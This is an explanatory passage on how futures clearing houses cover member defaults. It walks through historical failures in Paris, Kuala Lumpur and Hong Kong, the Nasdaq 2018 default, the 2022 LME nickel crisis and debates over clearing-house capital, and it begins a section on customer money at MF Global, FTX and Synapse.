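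If a member misses a payment, the clearing house can declare it in default and take over its position. The clearing house's book is then no longer matched, and it still owes money to the traders on the winning side. It tries to close out the position by trading in the market or auctioning it to other members. A modern clearing house covers any loss in a fixed order, first with whatever the defaulter has paid in, then with some of its own capital, and then with the default fund, a pool that members pay into to cover losses beyond a defaulter's own margin. If that runs out, it can call on the surviving members for more money.

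Suppose a broker is long 10,000 tons of sugar at €500 a ton and has paid initial margin of 10%, or €500,000. The price falls and the broker stops paying. The clearing house closes out the position at €380 a ton, a loss of €120 a ton, or €1.2 million.

| Source of money, in order | Available | Used | Loss still to cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defaulter's initial margin | €500,000 | €500,000 | €700,000 |
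| Defaulter's payment into the default fund | €100,000 | €100,000 | €600,000 |
| Clearing house's own capital | €200,000 | €200,000 | €400,000 |
| Other members' payments into the default fund | €300,000 | €300,000 | €100,000 |
| Further calls on surviving members | €300,000 | €100,000 | €0 |

If the clearing house had closed out the position at €450, the broker's own margin would have covered the whole loss. Each further €1 fall adds €10,000 to the loss, and members unconnected to the defaulter bear most of the cost of a long delay. If all the available funds run out, many clearing houses can impose losses on members directly or, as a last resort, "tear up" contracts by cancelling them at a price the clearing house sets. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Examining the Causes of Historical Failures of Central Counterparties* (2021) describes these powers and compares the three failures. None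 of the three institutions had a default fund shared by its members.

### Paris: one broker with more than half the market

The Caisse de Liquidation des Affaires en Marchandises (the Caisse) was the only clearing house for the Paris Commodity Exchange, which mainly traded white sugar. Bignon and Vuillemey (2017) reconstructed its collapse in *The Failure of a Clearinghouse*, using French archives that held the account records of the broker that brought it down.

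Between November 1973 and November 1974, the price of sugar in Paris rose from 1,300 to 8,100 francs a ton. Shops in several countries were running out of sugar, and the press attributed the high price to a real shortage. Private investors rushed into the market, almost all betting on a further rise, while the sellers were mostly sugar producers and dealers. Many of the investors used a broker named Maurice Nataf, who was unusually good at reaching them by telephone. His share of all open positions grew from 9% in January to 56% when he defaulted, at which point he held positions for about 600 clients.

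The Caisse charged every broker the same initial margin, about 10% of the price of sugar. For most of the year, the exchange also limited daily price moves to about 10%, so the margin would cover the worst possible day if the clearing house could sell at the limit price. But a price limit only forbids trades below a certain price. It does not oblige anyone to buy, and a clearing house holding half the market may find no buyers at all. The Caisse could charge a particular broker more, but according to a confidential Bank of France report from 1975, it had never done so.

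Prices began to fall on 21 November. By 2 December they had fallen 21% and hit the daily limit, now 300 francs, seven times. More than 90% of Nataf's clients had bought in October or November, close to the top. Some had no cash left, and some had not known that a broker could ask them for more money. Others stopped paying once they had placed an order to sell, even though nobody had bought. By 2 December, about half the clients owed Nataf more than they had deposited.

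The clearing houses in London and New York survived, even though sugar prices there followed much the same path as in Paris and London's margin was only 2%. Bignon and Vuillemey attribute this to the diversified financial institutions that played a large part in those markets. Critics of the Paris exchange blamed its price limits for trapping investors. Bignon and Vuillemey are less sure, because without the limits investors might have sold at even lower prices and defaulted anyway.

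Nataf's account with the Caisse fell 2 million francs below zero on 25 November. This was small compared with the 74 million he had paid in initial margin, and brokers often ran short for a day or two when the post was slow. But the shortfall kept growing, even though Nataf found another 21 million francs. The Caisse did not declare him in default until 2 December, when his losses had used up all his initial margin. In the meantime it broke its own rules by continuing to register his trades, almost half of which were purchases. It probably could not have sold such a large position in a week. But on 27 November the price did not hit the limit, and the Caisse could have sold part of the position then or hedged some of it in London and New York.

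If the price had fallen by the daily limit for one more day, two more brokers would have failed, and a longer fall might have brought down eight or ten. On 3 December the Caisse and the brokers' association persuaded the minister of commerce to close the market. They were relying on Article 22 of the sugar market's rules, which said that if exceptional circumstances such as war closed the market, all contracts would be settled at the average price of the last 20 trading days. That average was about 7,400 francs, while the latest price was 6,217. At 7,400 francs Nataf would be solvent again and the Caisse would lose nothing, because the sugar sellers would bear the difference. The sellers replied that a fall in prices was not a war, and refused to pay.

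The sellers, led by the sugar dealer Marcel Varsano, offered to take over Nataf's entire position at 6,217 francs. This was generous, since 6,217 was a limit price and sugar would have traded lower if the rules had allowed it. The Caisse refused the offer, which would have cost it 8.1 million francs, about a quarter of its market value, but could have let the market reopen at once. As world prices fell further, the sellers lowered their offer to 5,700 francs and kept it open even after sugar had become much cheaper, but the Caisse never accepted.

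A commercial court upheld the closure on 11 December, but an appeal court ruled in February that contracts must be settled at market prices. In June 1975 the Council of State, France's highest administrative court, annulled the minister's decision. Sugar was then at 1,450 francs a ton. The government appointed an administrator, and in December the parties agreed to share the losses. The sellers settled at 6,017 francs, giving up most of what they were owed. The associations of sugar producers, beet growers and brokers contributed 43 million francs, and the large shareholders sold their shares for one franc each. The French government paid nothing directly. The market reopened in January 1976 with a new clearing house.

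### Why waiting can pay

Bignon and Vuillemey explain the Caisse's behaviour as risk-shifting, also known as gambling for resurrection. Owners of a company close to failure may prefer a bad gamble to a certain loss, because they keep the winnings while creditors bear most of the losses. A clearing house with a matched book has no stake in which way prices move, but once a large member cannot pay, it benefits, as that member does, if the price reverses.

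A hypothetical clearing house has €30 million of its own capital and cannot call on its members for more. A member has missed a payment, and closing out its position today would cost €24 million. If the clearing house waits, there is a 30% chance that the price recovers and the member pays in full, and a 70% chance that the price falls further and the loss reaches €100 million.

| € million | Close out now | Wait, price recovers (30%) | Wait, price falls (70%) | Average if it waits |
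|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total loss | 24 | 0 | 100 | 70 |
| Left for shareholders | 6 | 30 | 0 | 9 |
| Loss that falls on others | 0 | 0 | 70 | 49 |

Waiting almost triples the expected loss but leaves the shareholders €3 million better off on average, because they cannot lose more than the €30 million they have put in. If the clearing house had capital of €120 million, they would want it to close out the position immediately, because that would leave them with €96 million, while waiting would leave them with an average of €50 million.

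More generally, let *E* be the clearing house's capital, *L* the loss from closing out now and *p* the chance of a rebound, and suppose that a further fall would wipe out the capital. Closing out leaves shareholders with *E* − *L*, and waiting leaves them with *pE* on average. Waiting is better for them whenever *L* is greater than (1 − *p*)*E*, so the temptation to wait is strongest when the loss is close to the whole of the capital. The prospect of future fees weakens that temptation, since a failed clearing house earns none. The damage to managers' reputations also weakens it, and the Reserve Bank of Australia points out that this is missing from the argument.

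The formula explains the Caisse's refusal of the later offer better than its refusal of the first. The stock market valued the Caisse at 31.8 million francs on 2 December, and the sugar sellers' first offer would have left shareholders with 23.7 million. Refusing it made sense for them only if they thought they had about a 75% chance or better of getting the Article 22 price. They may well have thought so, and the first court agreed with them. Any price below about 5,900 francs wiped out the company's value, so shareholders had nothing to lose by refusing the later offer of 5,700, however poor their chances in court.

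Some of the people involved stood to gain from a high price. The president of the Caisse, Gérard Bauche, still had a brokerage firm with a small long position. The president of the brokers' association ran the firm with the largest long position after Nataf's. Bignon and Vuillemey conclude that brokers with long positions dominated the Caisse, while sugar producers, who needed the market to survive, had too little influence. But the Caisse's statutes gave brokers only four of the twelve board seats and representatives of the commodity trades five, so the brokers could not have outvoted the rest of the board.

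Bignon and Vuillemey also looked for the same kind of behaviour among brokers. Brokers like Nataf also had nearly matched books, and they usually registered their trades only at the end of the day, so they could decide afterwards which client got which price. In the days after sugar prices began to fall, the Nataf clients with the most to lose paid significantly less when they bought. The evidence from sales is similar but weak, and the tests cover only about 70 purchases and fewer than 40 sales.

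The Caisse raised initial margin from 140 francs a ton to 800 over the year, roughly in step with the price, so it does not appear to have been lax about margin while prices were rising. The margin was usually more than enough to cover a one-day loss of a size seen about once in fifty trading days. The quality of Nataf's collateral improved in the last three months, as he paid more in cash and relied less on bank guarantees.

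Shareholders at that stage seemed to know there was some risk of failure and to want less of it. On average, the share price had gained 2.3% relative to the market by five days after a margin increase, even though higher margins discourage trading and so reduce a clearing house's fees. Shareholders who thought failure impossible should have disliked the increases. The main test covered only eight increases, but the result held up under several variations.

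*How Do Central Clearing Counterparties Fail?*, Bignon and Vuillemey's summary of their work, describes risk management during the boom as strong. This is fair for the general level of margin, but generous given that the Caisse let one broker take over more than half its market. Their more important finding is how quickly the Caisse's behaviour changed. A supervisor who inspected it in October would have found sensible margins and cautious shareholders, but little sign of what it would do in December.

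The journal version of *The Failure of a Clearinghouse*, by Bignon and Vuillemey (2020), gives more weight to the related risk that managers mislead the official who has to decide what happens next. The minister who closed the Paris market knew the rule book less well than the Caisse did. An independent, expert supervisor might have asked whether Article 22 applied before closing the market, rather than leaving the question to the courts.

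### Kuala Lumpur: a trader with six brokers

The Kuala Lumpur Commodity Exchange opened in 1980 and had the world's only futures market in palm oil. Between July 1983 and mid-January 1984, the price of palm oil rose by 275%. According to the Reserve Bank of Australia, the trader Loo Cheng Ghee began selling palm oil futures that January through the broker Sakapp Commodities. On 22 February, the exchange's clearing house asked Sakapp to restrict his trading. Loo then spread his trades across five other brokers.

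By early March, many of Loo's contracts were about to fall due. He had no palm oil to deliver, so he had to buy futures to cancel the ones he had sold, and his buying drove the price up further. The exchange imposed emergency limits on trading on 12 March, and all six brokers defaulted over the next two days. The Reserve Bank of Australia names the rapid reversal of a price boom as the main trigger in all three failures. That does not quite fit its own account of Kuala Lumpur, where the brokers defaulted because the price was still high, and it collapsed afterwards.

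Some people had warned about Loo's trading in January and February. The exchange and the clearing house reportedly did not act more firmly partly because board members held palm oil positions of their own and felt they had a conflict of interest. This is a simpler problem than risk-shifting, and more capital would not have solved it. The main regulator could not step in. A government inquiry later found that the regulator had no powers and that the people running it believed the market regulated itself.

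Traders had lost patience with the clearing house before the defaults. The Business Times (1984) of Singapore reported that on 5 March about ten of them paraded in Walt Disney masks to protest a decision that had deprived them of more than M$3 million in profits. The decision was apparently to deregister 763 lots that traders had sold the week before, and The Business Times reported continuing protests over the deregistration. When a clearing house deregisters trades, whatever its reasons, it withdraws the guarantee that traders rely on.

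Accounts differ on how much Loo was to blame. The Reserve Bank of Australia calls him the primary cause. But a former deputy minister who led an investigation told Malaysiakini (*Palm oil*) more than two decades later that somebody had engineered the high price. If so, Loo may have been a reckless speculator whom others had cornered, and restricting him alone would have helped them. In a speech to parliament that month, the opposition leader Lim Kit Siang described long-standing complaints that the exchange was a casino for speculators, brokers and its own officials (Lim 1984, *UMNO Youth action tantamount to declaration of no confidence*). He had political reasons to say so, but the official inquiry was almost as critical of how the government had supervised the market.

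Both the BIS and Bignon and Vuillemey date this failure to 1983, but newspapers from the time show that it happened in 1984. On 21 March 1984, The Business Times reported that the government had set up a tribunal to investigate the exchange and its clearing house. Two days later, the newspaper reported that palm oil futures had started trading again.

The price had fallen by more than half when the market reopened. A new clearing corporation took over the same year, according to *An Introduction to Bursa Malaysia Derivatives & the Malaysian Derivatives Market* (Abd Rahman, 2024). But a year later, trading volume was more than 95% below its level before the suspension.

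### Hong Kong: a guarantee with almost nothing behind it

Hong Kong divided the work between three organisations. The Hong Kong Futures Exchange ran the market, a separate clearing house set and collected margin, and the Hong Kong Futures Guarantee Corporation promised to pay if members could not. The official Davison Report of 1988 found that this arrangement confused responsibilities and prevented proper risk management. None of the three organisations acted to limit the largest positions, though all of them should have.

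The exchange had started trading futures on the Hang Seng index, the main measure of Hong Kong share prices, in May 1986. Volume rose from 31,000 contracts that month to 601,000 in September 1987. An investor named Robert Ng and a few associates held more than half of all long positions. Arbitrageurs held most of the short positions. Futures were unusually expensive compared with the shares in the index, so they sold the futures and bought the shares, expecting to profit from the difference whichever way the market went.

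On Monday 19 October 1987 the index fell by 11%, more than the initial margin of about 8% of a contract's value. The clearing house demanded another HK$192 million during the day and received nearly all of it. Then New York stocks fell by 22.6%, and on Tuesday the Hong Kong stock and futures exchanges closed for the remaining four days of the week. Members owed HK$382 million in margin that day and left HK$108 million unpaid.

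The guarantor had capital and reserves of about HK$22.5 million. Brokers estimated that HK$2 billion would cover a fall of 1,000 points in the index, which stood at more than 3,300. At that rate, the guarantor's own money would have covered a fall of about 11 points.

On Wednesday the chairman of the futures exchange asked the government to let it settle all contracts at Monday's closing price. As with Article 22 in Paris, this would have relieved the losing side at the expense of the winning side. It could also have made the crash worse, because the arbitrageurs held HK$5 billion to HK$6 billion of shares and were relying on their futures to protect them from a fall. Without that protection they would probably have sold the shares as soon as the stock exchange reopened. The Hong Kong government refused, avoiding the French minister's mistake.

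The government also turned down the brokers' proposal for a HK$2 billion rescue, half of it government money, but by the weekend it had accepted a package of the same size with the same split. The government's Exchange Fund lent HK$1 billion, and the guarantor's shareholders and a group of brokers lent HK$500 million each. The government's conditions were that the money be a loan at market interest rates, that the exchange get new managers, and that the arbitrageurs promise to keep their shares unless they closed out an equivalent futures position. Levies on futures and share trading would help repay the loan, so investors who had never bought futures also contributed.

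When the markets reopened on Monday 26 October, the index fell 33% and the futures 44%. The guarantor warned that it would have to stop guaranteeing trades. That evening the government and three banks arranged a second HK$2 billion loan, which expired unused the following April. The first loan was just large enough, as HK$1.795 billion of it was drawn. 45 members defaulted, and the exchange liquidated the positions of 34 of them.

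Cox's *Central counterparties in crisis* calls the Hong Kong rescue the only known example of a successful resolution of a clearing house, meaning an orderly rescue or winding-up led by the authorities. The futures market kept operating and the guarantor, unlike the Caisse in Paris, met its obligations. But monthly trading in the index contract fell from about 600,000 to between 30,000 and 40,000. The rescue also showed brokers in Hong Kong that the government would step in if the clearing system was about to collapse, which creates moral hazard. The guarantor's shareholders and the brokers risked losses on their own loans, which may have limited the moral hazard somewhat.

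### Who should stand behind the guarantee

Bignon and Vuillemey doubt that a clearing house could ever hold enough capital to remove the temptation to shift risk altogether, because the markets it guarantees are so large. They see an advantage in making surviving members share losses before the owners have lost everything, since the owners then gain less from a rebound. In the €30 million example, if the clearing house's loss stopped at €5 million and members paid the rest, waiting would benefit shareholders by €1.5 million on average instead of €3 million.

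Members would get less of the insurance they joined for. Owners with only €5 million at stake would also have less reason to turn away a fast-growing broker whose trades bring in fees. Bignon and Vuillemey leave open how large the owners' share should be. They also want more influence for members who use futures to protect a real business. The Paris settlement supports this, since sugar producers and beet growers paid 15 million francs to get their market back.

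International standards published in 2012 led clearing houses to build up default funds large enough to cover the failure of their largest one or two members. Members with outsized positions pay extra margin. Under such rules, Nataf's margin rate would have risen as his share grew, which might have led some of his clients to move to other brokers. The default fund would have been harder to arrange, because one large enough to absorb the failure of a broker with 56% of the market might have cost the other members more than they could afford.

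The Reserve Bank of Australia concluded in 2021 that better risk management and supervision had largely dealt with the causes of the three failures. But it acknowledged that clearing houses vary in how much they know about the clients behind their members' positions, and that they often rely on members to monitor those clients. A member can see only the trades a client makes through it, so a trader who spreads a position over six brokers, as Loo did, can still look harmless to each of them. This weakness reappeared in the nickel crisis of 2022.

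## Nasdaq's 2018 default, the 2022 nickel crisis and clearing houses too large to fail

The clearing houses in Paris, Kuala Lumpur and Hong Kong served fairly small markets. The collapse of the American investment bank Lehman Brothers in September 2008 was a much larger test, and clearing houses mostly passed it. Lehman's British subsidiary held interest rate swaps at the London clearing house LCH. In these contracts, one side typically pays a fixed rate and the other a rate that moves with the market. The BIS's *Two defaults at CCPs, 10 years apart* (2018) counts 66,390 swaps, with a notional value of $9 trillion. The two sides calculate interest on the notional value but never exchange it, so the possible loss is far smaller. LCH closed out the whole portfolio using about a third of the margin Lehman had paid in, and neither LCH nor its other members lost anything.

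Handling Lehman's cleared derivatives took three weeks. In *Central clearing and resolution*, Jon Cunliffe (2018), then a deputy governor of the Bank of England, compared this with Lehman's uncleared derivatives, whose counterparties claimed $51 billion and waited four years for the first payments.

The finance professor J. R. Varma recalls in *Lessons from the Nasdaq Clearing Default* that the Chicago exchange CME immediately auctioned the positions Lehman held there, and that Lehman's bankruptcy examiner complained bitterly about how much the estate lost. The law protected the exchange. Governments still concluded that clearing had worked where private contracts had not, and they soon made it compulsory for much of the derivatives market.

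### A trader who was his own broker

In 2018, almost exactly ten years after Lehman's collapse, a Norwegian electricity futures trader named Einar Aas did more damage to a clearing house than Lehman had done to LCH. Aas had been so successful that in 2016 he paid more tax than anyone else in Norway. In 2018 he was betting that the gap between Nordic and German electricity prices would shrink. Most traders clear through a bank or broker, but Aas was himself a member of Nasdaq Clearing in Stockholm, so he dealt with the clearing house directly.

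On Monday 10 September, weather forecasts and a change in German carbon policy widened the gap by €5.56, about 17 times a normal day's change. The largest previous daily move since 2011 was €1.60, according to Nasdaq Clearing's *Further information regarding Member Default* (2018). The gap had widened on each of the previous five trading days, by €2.65 in all, and Aas had met every demand for margin. On Monday he could not pay in full, and Nasdaq declared him in default at 8.20 the next morning.

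The sale of his portfolio left a loss of €114 million beyond his collateral. Nasdaq paid the first €7 million, and the other members paid the remaining €107 million through the commodities default fund. They had to replace about 68% of their contributions within days.

The fund was large enough partly because of good timing. It held €74 million on 1 March, according to *High stakes* (Karagiannopoulos, 2018). Nasdaq raised it to €133 million in June and €166 million on 1 September after its stress tests showed growing risk. The table compares the actual outcome with the effect the same loss would have had on the March fund, assuming the other layers of protection were the same size.

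| Source of money, in order | With September's fund | With March's fund |
|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq's first contribution | €7 million | €7 million |
| Commodity members' default fund | €107 million of €166 million | all €74 million |
| Nasdaq's second contribution | €0 | about €19 million |
| Fund shared with Nasdaq's other markets | €0 | about €14 million |

In the second case, firms that cleared only financial or seafood contracts could have paid for a bet on electricity. The March figure is uncertain, however. *Default at Nasdaq Clearing*, a blog post by the data company Clarus, used Nasdaq's public disclosures to put members' contributions at €153 million at the end of that month.

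### What the margin model assumed

Nasdaq set margin to cover at least 99.2% of the two-day price moves of the previous year, and added a 25% buffer. The excluded 0.8% is about two trading days a year, the days on which a member is most likely to default. A one-year window also leaves out rougher markets in earlier years.

The more important assumption was that Nordic and German prices would continue to move together. Because a loss on one half of Aas's position would normally come with a gain on the other, Nasdaq gave him a 50% discount on his margin. If each half required €4 of margin on its own, the discount would reduce the total from €8 to €4, roughly the widening that Nasdaq said its model could cover. Without the discount, the €8 would have more than covered the move of €5.56. Such a discount is reasonable in principle, since a trader with two offsetting positions is usually safer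 than one with a single large bet, but it fails when the prices stop moving together. Varma notes that modelling such relationships is still much less well understood than modelling the volatility of a single price.

The model also did not account for the size of Aas's position, and Nasdaq charged him nothing extra for it. Yet the Nordic power market had been shrinking for a decade, and a large position is expensive to sell in a thin market. A portfolio manager at a Swedish energy company told Karagiannopoulos that one player held about half of all open positions in one of the contracts. Nasdaq would not disclose Aas's share, and the Norwegian regulator found that he had not broken the legal position limits. If the portfolio manager was right, those limits did little to protect the clearing house.

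### An auction with four bidders

The price move was only 39% larger than the model covered, as the trade publication Risk.net pointed out in *Spotlight on auction in €114m Nasdaq clearing blow-up*, and that seems too small to explain the loss. Nasdaq said that Aas's portfolio accounted for less than 5% of the initial margin it held for commodities. Clarus put this pool at €1.5 billion in March, so he had paid in less than €75 million if the pool had not changed much. A loss 39% larger than his margin would have exceeded it by less than €30 million, and by less than €60 million even if the pool had doubled by September.

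Another Risk.net article, *A tale of two CCPs*, supports the lower estimate. It reported that Nasdaq's largest margin shortfall that quarter was €23 million and that this was probably Aas's. If so, about €90 million of the €114 million loss arose later, because prices kept moving or because the buyer got the portfolio at a steep discount.

Nasdaq had invited only four of its 166 members to bid. It said it wanted to avoid the extreme market movements that might have followed if everyone had known what it was selling. This is a real danger, because anyone who hears of a forced sale can trade ahead of it. But four bidders who know that the seller is in a hurry have little reason to offer a good price. Hester Serafini, who ran a clearing house at the rival exchange group ICE, described another approach in *Deconstructing a Default* (2018), an account of the debate by the industry association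 FIA. ICE could press members to bid by using non-bidders' default fund contributions first to cover losses. She also said, with the benefit of hindsight, that ICE would have charged Aas enough extra margin to cover the loss.

Sweden's financial regulator fined Nasdaq Clearing SEK 300 million for serious deficiencies, including weak checks on whether members could afford their obligations and a calculation error that made some margin calls too low (Finansinspektionen, *Nasdaq Clearing receives warning and administrative fine of MSEK 300*, 2021). Two days later the regulator clarified that it had not established any link between this error and the 2018 loss. An appeal court reduced the fine to SEK 250 million, and the decision became final in 2023. Nasdaq argued in court that the regulator had reviewed the same membership rules in 2015 and 2018 without objecting. Förvaltningsrätten i Stockholm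 (2021), the court that heard the first appeal, agreed that those reviews had led to no criticism but ruled that the regulator could still impose a penalty later. Official checks at DigiNotar had also found no problems before it failed.

Nasdaq maintained that the default also showed that its system worked. This is partly true, since trading continued, the members refilled the fund within a week and taxpayers paid nothing. But these facts do not settle whether the members should have paid almost all of the cost.

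### Nickel positions the exchange could not see

The London Metal Exchange (LME) and its clearing house, LME Clear, belong to the company that runs Hong Kong's stock exchange. In early 2022 the Chinese steel and nickel producer Tsingshan was betting that the price of nickel would fall. News reports at the time put its short position at around 150,000 tonnes, most of it in private deals with banks. A bank that agrees to buy nickel from a client in such a deal usually protects itself by selling nickel on the exchange. If the price rises, the bank must immediately pay margin to the clearing house, and it relies on the client to pay the bank a similar amount.

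The price of nickel rose sharply after Russia, a large producer, invaded Ukraine. Traders with short positions bought nickel to limit their losses, which pushed the price up further. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) concluded in its *Final Notice* (2025) to the LME that the interaction between large private positions and the exchange's market was the biggest driver of the price swings. The LME could not see those positions at the time. Private deals with banks hid the size of the bets in London, much as Loo had hidden the size of his in Kuala Lumpur by spreading it across six brokers.

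On Monday 7 March the price of nickel for delivery in three months rose from just under $30,000 a tonne to $50,300. LME Clear had issued record margin calls of $3.5 billion on Friday, and on Monday morning it called for $5.1 billion. Several members paid late, and one had not paid by the end of the day. Senior managers discussed capping the price or suspending trading, but decided the market was not yet disorderly.

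The LME had an automatic safeguard in its price bands, which rejected orders too far from recent prices. On Monday one of the wider bands restricted trading for the first time since the exchange introduced them in 2018. But the staff who operated the bands had learned to think of them as protection against typing errors and faulty algorithms. When the bands blocked genuine trades, the staff widened them or switched them off.

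The managers with the power to suspend the market were all in London and off duty overnight. Nobody had told the Hong Kong team, which ran the market in the early hours, how worried the managers were about margin, or asked it to call if the price kept rising. At 4.49 on Tuesday morning, London time, with nickel at $60,000, the Hong Kong team switched off the price bands. By 6.08 the price had reached $101,365. A board member who happened to wake at about 5.30 saw the prices on a phone, and senior managers began discussing them shortly after six. The LME suspended nickel trading at 8.15, by which time the price had fallen to around $80,000.

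### The cancelled trades

At 12.05 the LME announced that it was cancelling every nickel trade made since midnight. These trades were worth about $12 billion.

The exchange's defence starts from the margin its clearing house, LME Clear, would have had to collect if the trades had stood. The Court of Appeal (2024) explained in *Elliott Associates LP & Anor v The London Metal Exchange & Anor* that LME Clear would have had to base its next call on the prices of those trades, for a total of $19.75 billion, almost four times Monday's record. Members normally have an hour to pay a call made during the day. If several had defaulted, LME Clear would have had to sell their positions in a market where nobody knew what nickel was worth, and further losses could have reached members who had nothing to do with nickel. The FCA, which had no reason to favour the LME, also thought that a call of this size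 would probably have caused multiple defaults.

Critics accuse the LME of protecting the losing side at the winners' expense. Cancelling the trades deprived sellers of high prices and spared buyers from paying them. The hedge fund Elliott had bought options in 2021 that let it buy nickel at $23,000 to $27,000 a tonne, and it said the cancellation cost it about $456 million in profits. The trading firm Jane Street put its loss at $15 million. Tsingshan and other short sellers benefited, as did the banks and brokers that would have had to cover their losses. LME Clear also had an interest, since a chain of defaults would have used up some of its own capital. The Caisse in Paris had sought a similar effect from Article 22 when it tried to settle at a price that would have kept its largest broker solvent.

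Elliott and Jane Street sued the LME. Elliott argued that the LME had given it no chance to object, had not investigated why prices were rising and had not worked out when the market became disorderly. The last argument had some merit, because the LME also cancelled trades from the first hours of the morning, before the price reached $60,000. The High Court rejected both claims in *R Elliott Associates LP Ors. v. The London Metal Exchange Anor* (2023), and the Court of Appeal dismissed Elliott's appeal in October 2024. The law required the LME to have the power to cancel trades after extreme price moves, and everyone who traded there had accepted its rules.

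The courts were deciding whether the LME had acted lawfully, which is a lower standard than whether it had acted well. British law also protects an exchange from paying damages for its regulatory decisions unless it acted in bad faith or breached human rights. This protection lets managers act quickly in an emergency, but traders who lose money because of the exchange's honest mistake usually bear the loss themselves.

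The LME's defence is persuasive about the situation at eight o'clock on Tuesday morning but much less so about the hours before. In March 2025 the FCA fined the LME £9.2 million for failures in its controls, the first such fine for a British exchange. It found that the price had risen faster than the bands would have allowed had they worked as designed. Senior managers did not learn until about 9 March, after they had cancelled the trades, that their own staff had switched the bands off. The LME accepted that its systems had let the price rise more quickly. It also pointed out that the FCA had not found that the bands could have prevented the disorder, according to Clifford Chance's *FCA LME fine highlights disorderly market control weaknesses* (2025). Even if the bands could not have prevented it, a slower rise would at least have given managers more time to respond.

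Nickel trading resumed on 16 March 2022, but not during Asian hours until a year later. The LME now requires weekly reports of large private positions and limits daily price moves to 15%. The reports address the main cause of the crisis. The price limit may also help, although the one Paris had in 1974 did not attract any buyers.

### Compulsory clearing

Banks that trade interest rate swaps have less choice about using a clearing house than nickel traders, who could trade less on the LME if they lost confidence in it. At a 2009 summit in Pittsburgh, G20 leaders agreed that standard derivatives should go through clearing houses. They wanted to avoid a repeat of 2008, when nobody knew who would suffer if Lehman or the insurer AIG could not pay. By the time Bignon and Vuillemey summarised their Paris research on VoxEU, more than 70% of derivatives worldwide went through a clearing house.

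The rule does not require a particular clearing house, but traders prefer the one most others already use, because more of their purchases and sales then cancel out. In a 2017 speech, Mark Carney, then governor of the Bank of England, said that LCH handled over 90% of the world's cleared interest rate swaps and 98% of those in euros (*A Fine Balance*). Now that Britain has left the European Union, the EU would like more of this business on its own territory. But it has repeatedly extended its temporary permission for European firms to use London's clearing houses, most recently until June 2028, because ending their access would be too disruptive. Browser makers had the same difficulty with Symantec, but resolved it in only 19 months.

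About five years after the Pittsburgh summit, a Bank of England official borrowed the phrase "super-systemic" to describe clearing houses. They had become so important partly because governments required firms to use them. That requirement makes it hard for governments to let a clearing house fail, since doing so would punish firms for following the rules. It also makes it harder for customers to leave a careless clearing house, which weakens the usual check on intermediaries.

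### How much of its own money a clearing house should risk

Nasdaq's €7 million was only 6% of the loss. EU law required a clearing house to risk an amount equal to a quarter of its minimum capital. For Nasdaq this came to SEK 129 million, and it set aside SEK 145 million, including SEK 70 million (the €7 million) for commodities. The requirement depends mainly on the clearing house's own costs and risks, so it does not necessarily grow when members take larger positions.

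Members want clearing houses to risk more of their own money, because a clearing house would then lose more if it set margins too low. Clearing houses compete for business, and low margins attract traders. Chris Perkins, who ran a clearing business at Citigroup, told the FIA's conference that some clearing houses had cut their initial margin by more than 10% within a year. He complained that members had to share a €107 million loss when they had agreed that the defaulter should pay.

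Clearing houses reply that their members bring in the risk and should bear it. Matthias Graulich of Eurex Clearing in Germany said that having to put up 10% of the default fund would cost his company the equivalent of two years' profits. Terry Duffy, who ran CME, argued that members might trade more recklessly if the clearing house had to pay first. Duffy's argument is the weaker of the two, because a defaulter's own margin is used before the clearing house pays anything. But members who expect someone else to pay may make less effort to bid in an auction or report a dangerous rival.

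A simple calculation suggests that putting a clearing house's own capital at risk gives it only part of the incentive it needs to charge enough margin. Suppose that charging more margin would cut the yearly chance of a €114 million loss from 2% to 1%, but would lose the clearing house €1 million a year in fees as traders left. The higher margin would prevent an expected loss of €1.14 million a year, so the clearing house and its members would gain overall. But with only €7 million of its own capital at stake, the clearing house would save just €70,000 a year and have no financial reason to raise margin. It would need €100 million at stake to break even, and few owners would accept that. Fines can provide some of the missing incentive. Nasdaq's final fine of SEK 250 million was more than three times what the default itself had cost it.

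After the default, Nasdaq refilled its own part of the commodity fund and added a temporary layer of SEK 200 million, which it would use before any of the members' money. When the temporary period ended in December 2018, it set its first contribution for commodities at SEK 200 million until further notice, up from SEK 70 million before the default. The EU has since required clearing houses to hold a second layer of their own capital, equal to 10–25% of their minimum capital, which they must use before asking surviving members for extra money. This modest change leaves members with most of the losses and a good reason to want more say in how clearing houses set margin.

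### Planning for a failure

A bank can fail because of its own bad loans while other banks are healthy, but a large clearing house would probably fail only after several of its members had defaulted, in the middle of a wider crisis. Cunliffe therefore argued that the authorities need a different plan for clearing houses. The authorities cannot simply close a clearing house and pay off its customers, because every open contract depends on it, and no competitor may be able to take over a business of LCH's size within a weekend.

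Britain and the EU have passed laws that let the authorities take control of a failing clearing house, keep it running and impose losses on its owners and members. The authorities can also reduce the payments due to members whose positions have gained. This resembles what the LME did to Elliott, except that a public authority would make the decision instead of a company with its own money at stake, and anyone left worse off than in an ordinary insolvency could claim compensation. A central banker said in a speech published by the BIS in October 2024 that these regimes were credible. No authority has yet had to use one on a large clearing house.

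The United States is extending compulsory clearing to the market for its government bonds, the world's largest bond market. The Securities and Exchange Commission adopted the requirement in December 2023. In February 2025 it postponed the deadlines by a year, to 31 December 2026 for outright purchases and sales and 30 June 2027 for repos, which are short-term loans secured by bonds. Most of the business is likely to go to the Fixed Income Clearing Corporation (FICC), which has long dominated the clearing of these bonds, although CME and ICE want a share.

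In late October 2026, traders were still arguing about who would cover a default. FICC planned to separate members' margin from the money that covers other members' losses. Pielichata (2026) reported in *Non-bank dealers urge rethink on FICC default fund reshuffle* that this would reduce the capital banks have to hold, but that non-bank dealers warned they would bear a disproportionate share of the risk.

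## Customer money lost at MF Global, FTX and Synapse

Customers of a broker, an exchange or a payment app expect to get their money back whatever happens to the firm. Unlike clearing members, who know that their payments into a default fund may cover another member's losses, these customers have not agreed to cover anyone else's losses. Firms are required to segregate customers' money to protect that expectation.

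MF Global, a large American futures broker, broke the rule during a few days of panic in October 2011. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX broke it by design, through an exception written into its software more than three years before the exchange collapsed in November 2022. Synapse, an American company that connected payment apps to banks, kept such poor records that when it went bankrupt in 2024, nobody could establish whose money was missing. It is still unclear whether anybody took any.

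### One account for thousands of customers

US law on futures brokers, as reproduced by FindLaw, requires a broker to treat customers' money as belonging to the customers and to account for it separately. The broker may not mix customers' money with its own or use one customer's money to support another's trades. But it may "for convenience" keep all its customers' money in the same bank accounts.

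Firms usually pool customer money because it is cheap. A broker passes margin to a clearing house every day, and with a pooled account it can set some customers' gains against others' losses and make a single payment. With separate accounts, it would have to make thousands of payments and find a bank willing to open and check thousands of accounts. But with a pooled account the bank sees only one balance, and only the broker's own books show how much belongs to each customer.

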